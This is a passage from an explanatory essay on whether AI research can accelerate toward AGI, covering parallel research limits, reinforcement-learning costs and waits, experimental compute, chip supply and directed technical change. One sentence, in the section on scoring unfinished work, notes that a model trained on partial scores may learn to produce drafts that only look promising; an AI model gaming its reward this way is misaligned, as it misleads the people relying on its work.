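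We can't tell from past data which row applies. If AI software has improved more slowly than the research effort behind it grew, progress on fixed inputs will not explode with or without a cap. If it has improved faster, as some estimates suggest, the outcome still depends on the cap. So Trammell does not claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He adds that automated research could also speed up because individual AI systems become better at judging which ideas are worth trying, which would not require a larger workforce.

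Trammell's model is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, criticized the model, and a reader who recommended it online thought he was right about its use for predicting dates but not about its account of what follows automation. Trammell thinks that a shortage of research input has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using that input in parallel. If that is still true of AI, money for more researchers and chips will help for now, and the cap will become important mainly once AI can do most of the research.

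### If each round has a minimum length

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the "generation time", the time it takes for AI to improve AI once. It can be seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around itself, months when it improves the main training run, and decades when it has to help invent a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest types of improvement are the least promising on their own, because an agent that keeps redesigning its tools will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

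Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are instead 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows 16-fold every year. There is no singularity in this version, but progress is still far faster than today's.

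Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the delay from training. He describes it as a rough research note. It starts from the point at which AI fully automates AI research and assumes that progress would accelerate if models did not need retraining. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the acceleration take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the acceleration takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

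Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. On these figures, long training runs would cause a delay of months rather than decades. The figures apply only after full automation, so we can't use them to estimate how long the remaining human work will take.

### What shortens a sequence

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered months-long training and costly experiments, and found possible workarounds. Some proposed remedies shorten a sequence of steps, while others only let a laboratory run more sequences in parallel.

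| Remedy | Effect on the sequence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | Shorten it, because every computation finishes sooner | New chips take years to develop and manufacture |
| More chips of the same speed | Shorten training up to the critical batch size, then mostly add parallel runs | Updates still have to wait for one another |
| Smaller test runs | Shorten each round and let more tests run at once | Small models may not predict how large ones behave |
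| Further training of a finished model | Replaces a long run with shorter ones | The original model may limit the improvement |
| More efficient training | Shortens the run to a given level of ability | Companies may use the savings for a larger model |
| AI agents that share context | Cut the time spent on handovers, but mostly add parallel work | Experiments take as long as before |

Post-training, the further training of a finished model, is probably the most important remedy in the near term, because a company can repeat it without waiting for new chips. But if AGI requires a design change that a finished model can't adopt, someone still has to train a new model.

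Unlike human researchers, AI researchers could also be replaced with a smaller number that think much faster. One participant in an online discussion of parallel research argued that a company could do this using the same chips. In an idealized case, it might run 10,000 copies at a hundred times human speed instead of a million at human speed. The more wasteful parallel work is, the more the company gains by running fewer, faster copies. This shortens the thinking between experiments, but not the experiments themselves.

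### Measuring the limit

Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each group makes. Beyond some group size, additional agents will mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group can get before this happens.

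His suggested problem comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. The experiment would have to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. One way would be to start from the same record and compare a hundred agents working for one day with one agent working for a hundred days. The total effort would be the same, so if the hundred agents did worse, the gap would show how much progress is lost by working in parallel.

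*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind Trammell's article, also suggests studying the contest's past records. If two improvements work equally well alone and together, different teams could have found them at the same time. If one helps only after the other has been added, the other probably had to come first.

Neither proposal has produced a published estimate that could fill in the table above. Even a successful speedrun experiment would measure coordination much better than waiting time, because a NanoGPT run takes minutes. To measure waiting time, Ord suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report how long each of their loops takes, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

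## Is reinforcement learning such a slow step?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the loops whose length Ord wants laboratories to report. The leading AI companies have relied on it heavily since late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained through RL to work through a problem at length before it answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the computing power used for RL grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

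Someone who calls RL a bottleneck may mean that it takes months no matter how many chips a company owns, that it uses too much computing power, or that it can't teach an AI to learn the way people do. People often treat these claims as one, although money would help with each to a different degree.

### How a model learns from scored attempts

RL comes after pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In a typical run, the model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, scoring the solution 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored above the average for that problem, and less likely to write solutions like the others. The updated model then attempts the next batch of problems.

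In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems per update and 16 attempts at each. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are right or all wrong, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. RL of this kind therefore needs tasks the model can already do some of the time, and an automatic way to score them.

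### Waiting for attempts to finish

In RL, the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them, whereas pre-training uses text that already exists. Suppose a company trains a model on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the model works at human speed, and it needs 500 updates. If each update has to wait for attempts by the latest version of the model, the run takes 4,000 hours, or about 167 days. Extra machines allow more attempts per update but do not shorten the run, because each attempt still takes eight hours. If the model works ten times faster than a person, the run takes about 17 days.

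Reinforcement learning is a serial step, and it takes longer when the tasks are longer. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates, on maths problems where the model could write only about 14,000 tokens per attempt. If each attempt took eight hours, 7,400 updates in strict sequence would take almost seven years. A reader of the AI safety organization Redwood Research's blog asked whether training an AI for month-long work would require month-long attempts.

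Waiting is already a problem with much shorter tasks. Generating attempts takes 50% to 80% of the time for each update, according to *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for RL training. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest attempt in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median. Many chips then sit idle until it finishes, and adding more chips doesn't solve the problem.

Many developers no longer wait for the whole batch to finish. In asynchronous training, the model keeps generating attempts, and developers update it as soon as enough of them are complete, even if the longest are still running. The Chinese company DeepSeek now does this for nearly all of its RL, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It had tried starting a new problem whenever all the attempts at an old one were finished, but a single long attempt could delay the rest of the attempts at that problem.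 *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids this by making one attempt per problem and learning from it as soon as it ends.

The drawback is that some attempts come from a version of the model several updates old. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let training run up to eight updates ahead of the attempts. If the same gap worked for eight-hour tasks, the company could start a new batch and update the model every hour. The table applies this to the example of 500 updates, and to tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours.

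| Length of task for a person | Strict sequence, human speed | Strict sequence, ten times human speed | Ten times human speed, up to eight updates ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 167 days | 17 days | 2 days |
| 160 hours | 9 years | 11 months | 6 weeks |

The overlap in the last column takes money, because the company needs enough machines to run eight batches at once. The exact figures are optimistic, since the limit of eight comes from short maths problems. *DARTS* (2026) warns that learning from outdated attempts can make training unstable and the model worse. Short attempts also finish first, so the model could start by learning only from those. The method in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by generating several batches before the first update. It also ignores any part of a long attempt that is too old.

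A company can also score work before it is finished. If a program can check an eight-hour task every hour, the model can learn from the first hour before the task ends. Khatri and colleagues list more frequent rewards as a subject for future work. Partial scores suit software, where tests can check one component at a time. They are riskier for a research project whose value shows only at the end, because the model may learn to produce drafts that only look promising.

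A faster model doesn't help much when the task itself involves waiting. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026), agents learn to operate mobile apps through many rounds of real interaction, and a faster model doesn't make the apps respond sooner. Some AI research tasks involve longer waits. If the task is to improve a training method and each trial takes a week on the chips, even a faster model needs at least a week per attempt.

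Long attempts delay AGI only if models have to train on tasks as long as the ones they will eventually do. If skills learned on one-hour tasks carry over to month-long ones, companies can mostly avoid the wait.

### How much computing power RL needs

Ord's argument that RL lengthens timelines is about cost. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he relied on charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3. They show how scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, change as the model gets either more RL training or more computing power when answering.

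Giving the finished o1 model 100 times as much computing power to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. The chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared RL with pre-training, which had grown about 100-fold with each generation of GPT models. Earlier estimates suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to improve as much as it would from one of those 100-fold increases. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, Ord concluded that the same improvement would take about a million times as much RL.

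Increasing RL was still cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, ten times as much RL makes total training only 9% more expensive. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, as an xAI chart suggested it did for Grok 4, ten times as much RL makes total training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought they might be able to afford one more tenfold increase, but not another millionfold increase.

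The cost is high partly because a model learns so little from each attempt. In pre-training, the model's predictions are checked at every word, but a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the gain from the longest chains of reasoning at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Tasks can be much longer. In one set of tests by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, o3 used about 16 million tokens per task, including both what it read and what it wrote.

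Longer attempts also use up the extra computing power. In a later discussion, Ord calculated that if attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times as much computing power allows only ten times as many updates.

The evidence for the exact figures is weak. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis of the o1 charts, and the training curves cover only one competition and one company's models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also describes the data on RL as thin, and says that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. One commenter expected better returns once companies had improved their training data as much as they had increased their computing power. The commenter's guess implies that a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, instead of a million times.

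### Do controlled experiments agree with Ord?

MattJ, who had defended RL in the discussion under Ord's post, cited two new papers as evidence that the obstacle might be a lack of know-how. Bouchard asked whether either paper gave a figure for how performance improves with computing power, and whether it was better than Ord's. Both papers give such figures, but they can't be compared directly with Ord's.

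Khatri and colleagues did much of the first one's work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip) to compare ways of doing RL, mostly on maths. The score follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They report a B of about 2 for their best recipe, which implies that going from a fifth of the possible gain to four-fifths takes only about four times as much computing power. That range is the steep middle of the curve, and the possible gain ends where their small model solved about 61% of the problems. Beyond that range, more computing power adds very little with the same recipe.

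The ceiling rose from 52% to 61% when Khatri and colleagues calculated one layer of the model with more precise numbers. A larger model matched the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the RL computing power, although this leaves out the extra computing power needed to pre-train it. These results support MattJ's view that know-how matters a great deal. They also show how extrapolating a trend like Ord's can mislead in either direction, because companies may improve their methods faster or slower than they did while the charts were being made.

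Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on maths problems. They found that each doubling of computing power removes the same percentage of a model's remaining errors. This percentage is higher for larger models, but it grows little beyond 32 billion weights. They also found that models could practise on the same problems up to 25 times without significant harm. This is more encouraging for a company short of data than MattJ's reading of the paper, which was that the quality of data limits performance. At 100 times, the models overfitted, adapting too closely to those problems.

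Newer results mostly make RL look more predictable, but they don't suggest that it needs little compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth gains from RL in a frontier model, including on tasks that were not part of its training. On the training tasks, success rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each further gain of the same size needs several times more updates than the last. Ord described the same pattern of steeply rising compute. Meta is reporting on its own product, however, and doesn't give enough detail to check Ord's figures.

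At Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues studied agents in two video games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). Their formulas accurately predicted how well agents would perform with up to 100 times more computing power. Each tenfold increase made an agent good enough to beat its predecessor roughly four times out of five. However, they found irregularities in one of the games and argue that such laws will not exist for every environment.

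According to their fitted exponents, the best way to use 100 times as much computing power is to make the network about seven times as large and the batches three to six times as large, and to run only about two to four times as many updates. Most of the extra work can therefore happen in parallel. If language models behave similarly, which nobody has shown, spending far more on RL would lengthen the sequence of updates only moderately.

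A company with enough money can, for a while, buy the large amount of computing power that reinforcement learning needs. On Ord's figures, nobody could pay for a millionfold increase, so further progress would have to come from better methods, larger models or some other way of using the money.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different objection, which more computing power would not resolve. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that companies pay for huge numbers of specially built RL tasks to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, because they learn on the job. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon do the same, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

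Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist, whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it makes no sense to build a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. In an earlier post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own production work, and the experience had made him expect AGI later.

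Patel's dilemma is too strict. Training a skill once and copying it to every user can be worthwhile even if models could learn it on the job, and he concedes this for common tools such as browsers. His better point is that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company or a task, which AI cannot reliably pick up. He thinks it may be another five to ten years before AI can learn on the job as well as a human. He expects AGI, which he defines as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two.

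Experiments on how far RL training carries over from one task to another give him some support. The models that Tan and colleagues trained on maths barely improved at coding or science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained two models on maths and found that some other skills improved and some declined.

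Cheng and colleagues then tested whether one of their models had learned new ways to solve problems. On average, it used fewer different strategies per question after RL (2.66 instead of 3.24), so training had mostly made some of its existing strategies more common. But 12.7% of its answers after RL used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. This is only weak evidence that it learned new strategies, because the original model might have used them too if it had been given more attempts.

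A commenter who drew on *AI 2027* gave Patel two replies. One was that AI does not need to learn on the job to speed up research into how it could. If the problem would take another 5 to 15 years at today's pace, AI that writes all the code and analyses experiments well might reduce that to one to three years. Patel had already called it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The commenter's reply is more convincing, since a tool can speed up research into an ability it lacks. But by Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup requires AI to help with at least 80% of the work, and it may not be able to help with that much when the main difficulty is finding the right idea.

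The other reply was that models may not need to learn as people do. With enough varied practice, they might become good at keeping notes and working out an unfamiliar job as they go. Alternatively, thousands of copies of a model could collect experience, build their own training tasks and pass on what they learned to a new version. Even if this took a thousand times as much data as a person needs, the group could learn new jobs faster than people do. The commenter accepted that using many copies would not work for something like winning a war, which they could not all practise at once.

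Notes and long memory may solve part of the problem. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* looks at how much experience fits into a model's context, the text and images it can consider at once. A million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, while 10 billion would hold about eight months. If models can learn well from such a record, the remaining problem is mostly engineering and cost. If they can't, researchers need a better method, and Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes the innovation needed as far less predictable than the reasoning models were.

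Bouchard made a similar point about efficiency in the discussion under Ord's post. She wrote that someone could have made RL vastly more efficient seven years earlier, so the recent progress of language models is no reason to expect such a gain soon. She doubted that the extra chips would help, since a researcher can test a promising idea on a few of them and the field may be short of ideas instead. But Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in large ones, so a researcher who relies on small tests can pick the wrong idea. Their results don't show that large budgets produce the ideas.

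MattJ replied that the record of RL in chatbots was a poor guide, because companies had first used it to make models polite and helpful, and only later to make them more capable. He said the sceptics would be right if RL-trained systems did not become substantially more capable within 18 to 24 months, despite continued investment.

### What the gains since late 2024 show

About a year into MattJ's test period, the evidence leans against the sceptics. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose steeply in 2026, well after Ord's warning about the end of cheap RL. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of this rise came from RL and how much from better pre-training or longer thinking. The large gains from o1 to o3 don't settle the question of cost either, because RL was still a small part of companies' spending at the time.

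The same gains are weak evidence of how long the waits will become. By late 2025, o3 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half, so waiting had not prevented progress on tasks up to that length. Many developers did the extra work of training asynchronously, which suggests that they were already losing a lot of time to the waits. Month-long tasks are a much harder test, particularly if they involve experiments that can't be sped up.

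A good deal of AI research has not needed Patel's missing idea. Models that do not learn on the job as people do already complete a substantial part of Anthropic's work, which weakens his argument that such models could not help find the idea. AGI may still need it, because the remaining work may depend more on what a researcher has learned over months on the same project, and RL on separate tasks with automatic scores does little to teach that.

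## Is computing power for experiments the real limit?

Many ways of shortening a wait need extra machines, such as running eight batches of RL attempts at once. Testing research ideas needs them too. Experimental compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to test ideas, rather than to train or run the models it releases.

More chips would end a shortage of compute for experiments, but not the wait for a serial step. Suppose a team wants to test 200 ideas, each test takes a week, and the team has enough chips to run ten tests at a time. Testing all the ideas would take 20 weeks, or one week with 20 times as many chips.

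However, chips are scarce, and new factories take years to build. If tests like these limit the speed of AI research, the redirection argument depends on how many extra chips money can buy and how soon.

### How much goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for R&D in 2024, and that only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The total is based on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion.

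Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs by adding up the likely costs for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, which used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The total is less certain, because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of the year.

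Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are shares of spending, not of computation performed, and experiments use chips less efficiently than large runs do because chips sit idle between tests and after failed jobs. Besides experiments, the rest of the spending pays for generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release.

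Spending a large share of its money on computing power for experiments doesn't prove that a company's progress is limited by experiments. The company may have no other way to improve its models. But it may also spend this much because computing power has been a better buy than more researchers. If so, it could manage with fewer chips once it had plenty of AI systems working as researchers.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

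Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out by estimating σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another, for researchers and computing power. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies keep the cost of their research as low as possible, then:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

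K is research computing power, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing power. σ is the slope of the line that best fits the data. For example, if the price of computing power halves relative to wages and companies respond by using twice as much per employee, σ is 1.

In this baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. Each halving of the relative price of computing power was associated with about six times as much computing power per employee, which would make computing power and employees strong substitutes.

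Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, a test close to full size needs more computing power too, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is:

E = x × (research computing power / training computing power)

The multiplier x accounts for what a company can learn from small tests. If it can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size one, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

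The same data support both results because computing power became much cheaper while models became much larger. As the price of computing power fell relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, so they seem to have been replacing people with something cheaper. But models grew faster than prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured this way, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising, so they probably can't do without it.

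Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. The baseline result also depends on how they calculate the price of computing power. When they used a different calculation, σ fell to 0.89, low enough for scarce chips to cap research.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their data. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. They also had no yearly figures for spending on research computing power, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training each year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

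Epoch AI's estimate implies that research used several times as much computing power as final training runs, not a third as much. This difference alone would not affect σ, because multiplying every observation by the same number moves the line without changing its slope. But a ratio that changed over time could make both results wrong. The second result is especially vulnerable, because using a fixed ratio means assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

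Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest better ways to measure σ. Laboratories could give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Do small tests show what works at full size?

If researchers can learn enough from tests at a thousandth of full size, a chip shortage matters much less. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that small tests are always enough. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without some of the main improvements from that period, and could account for less than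 a tenfold gain.

Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger models. The older recurrent networks needed about 8 times as much computing power as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computing power of 2023 models and estimate a gain of about 350-fold from switching to transformers.

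The other gain that grew with size came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing extra computing power between a larger model and more training text. The rule gave too little to text, partly because they had worked it out on small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's 2022 correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of computing power, assuming companies had been following the old rule. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the switch to transformers make up 88% of the gains the team can account for.

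Small tests are still useful. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, but by training several sizes and comparing the trends, the researchers could see that transformers gained more from scale. A laboratory could spot a promising design the same way, without a frontier-sized run. The smaller improvements to transformers since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested, so a test at one small size is enough for changes like those.

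A design that does worse than others at small sizes and better only at larger ones is much harder to find. Researchers can also misjudge a trend, and a small error grows large over a long extrapolation. The 350-fold figure is subject to this problem too.

### What researchers expect from the same chips

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced every employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the company's supply of chips for research and training grew at its usual rate. The company could then apply 900 times as much mental work to its experiments.

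Most of the researchers said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for chips. In the table, the second column gives the overall pace of AI progress, and the other columns give the speedup of only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
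|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

All five expected a real speedup, but they disagreed widely about how much waste there is to remove. One thought that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, and that AI might pick more of those. Another thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. One, discussing small tests, pointed out that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

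Forethought summarizes the answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. We can convert that range into a rough σ using the averaging formula from earlier, with equal weight on thinking and computing power. With 900 times as much thinking and the same computing power, research goes twice as fast if σ is 0.5 and about 20 times as fast if σ is 0.93. The researchers' guesses therefore imply a σ between Whitfill and Wu's two results and below 1, where chips eventually set a ceiling. If some of the extra research duplicates other work, the implied σ is higher. This evidence is weak because the interviewers found all five researchers through their own contacts and expected them to be more optimistic than most about the speed of progress.

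More efficient training lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, but not necessarily more experiments near the frontier. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that training needs, the laboratory can run twice as many tests that reach a given level of ability. But if it also puts the savings into a more capable large model, it needs tests at that higher level, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu note. Small tests may also benefit less than large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues as finding efficiency gains of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale.

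A laboratory can still free up chips by limiting the size of its largest training run. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which did not expect this to continue with GPT-6.

### How fast can money add chips?

The total computing power of AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Forecasts of rapid progress toward AGI generally assume growth of this kind, so new money can make up for a shortage left out of those forecasts only if it adds chips beyond that growth.

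Adding chip production capacity takes a long time in 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals, plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion this year and has nearly 20 plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). In October it announced another plant for 3-nanometre chips, the type that most new AI processors use. Volume production there is planned for the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. More spending can't bring that date forward by much, because TSMC has to build and equip the clean rooms first.

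TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, so the rapid growth in AI computing power must come mostly from better chips and from AI taking factory space from other products. The factory space left to take is running out. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and could take 86% in 2027. That would increase AI's share by more than 40%, but taking all the remaining output after that would increase it by only another 16%.

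Finished chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's packaging capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. But chipmaking equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six.

Memory may stay scarce for longer. The type that AI chips need uses about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. Money Today (2026) reports that shortages may last until at least 2028, even though Samsung and SK Hynix are speeding up their expansion. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed its supply beyond 2030, but Tom's Hardware points out that the company profits from shortages.

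Electricity looks like less of a limit for now. TSMC sent teams to the United States to check on data centres and their power supply, and found the cloud companies well prepared. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC still sees more demand than it can supply after allowing for power and its customers' finances, and that it expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it is also spending its own money on factories that would stand idle if customers couldn't power the chips.

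While supply is this tight, some of the extra money only raises prices. TSMC is reportedly considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20%. Customers who want more capacity than their original allocation may have to pay up to 25% more for some chips.

One laboratory can still add chips faster than the industry by outbidding other users. SpaceX, for example, already rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the frontier laboratories, so they could more than double their own by buying or renting the rest. They could do this only once, and further growth beyond the current trend would need chip production to speed up. Epoch AI thinks that would require "dramatic economic changes", with capital spending on AI already close to $1 trillion a year.

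## Do funding incentives direct effort to the slow step?

Money can shorten a slow research step only if somebody spends it there. The redirection argument assumes that somebody will, because AGI would be so valuable. AI companies clearly pay for more chips, but they know what a chip does and roughly when it will arrive, and they don't know either of those things about a missing idea.

### Why a slow step becomes more valuable

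Suppose research depends equally on two kinds of work, and AI makes one of them ten times as plentiful. In the averaging formula from earlier, a 1% improvement in a step raises total research output by this percentage:

(step's output)^p / (sum of both outputs, each to the power p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Before AI, the answer is 0.5% for both steps. Afterwards it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

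| σ | Gain from improving the slow step by 1% | Gain from improving the fast step by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 0.76% |

The incentive shifts towards the slow step only if σ is below 1. The delay argument also depends on a low σ, so the conditions that make a step a bottleneck also make it more rewarding to work on. If σ is above 1, companies will neglect the slow step, but this does little harm because they can replace it with other work.

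At σ = 0.5, improving the slow step is worth ten times as much as improving the fast one, so a company gains more from improving the slow step unless doing so costs more than ten times as much. If AI makes the other work a hundred times as plentiful, the slow step is the better investment unless improving it costs more than a hundred times as much. Better AI therefore strengthens the incentive to work on whatever AI can't do.

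Economists call the study of such choices directed technical change. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) connects it to work on "induced innovation" in the 1960s. In these models, a scarce input is expensive, so technology that gets more out of it is profitable. But an abundant input has more users, which gives inventors a larger market. When σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger than the market-size effect, so inventors favor technology that gets more out of the scarce input.

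### How companies find the obstacle

The models assume that firms know which improvements are available. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that the profit motive alone explains little about which problem people attack next, because a firm gains from cutting any of its costs. He thought that imbalances within the technology often directed engineers to a particular problem, and he called these and similar pressures "focusing devices".

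In the 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began using a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub much faster than their drills could hollow out the inside. They could not benefit fully from it until they adopted a drill with an oil channel, which cooled the cutting edge and let them drill faster. In 1900, the developers of a new steel for cutting tools showed it cutting at 80 to 100 feet a minute. Heavy cuts in hard material had previously reached 22 at most. Existing machines could not stand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned almost every part of them.

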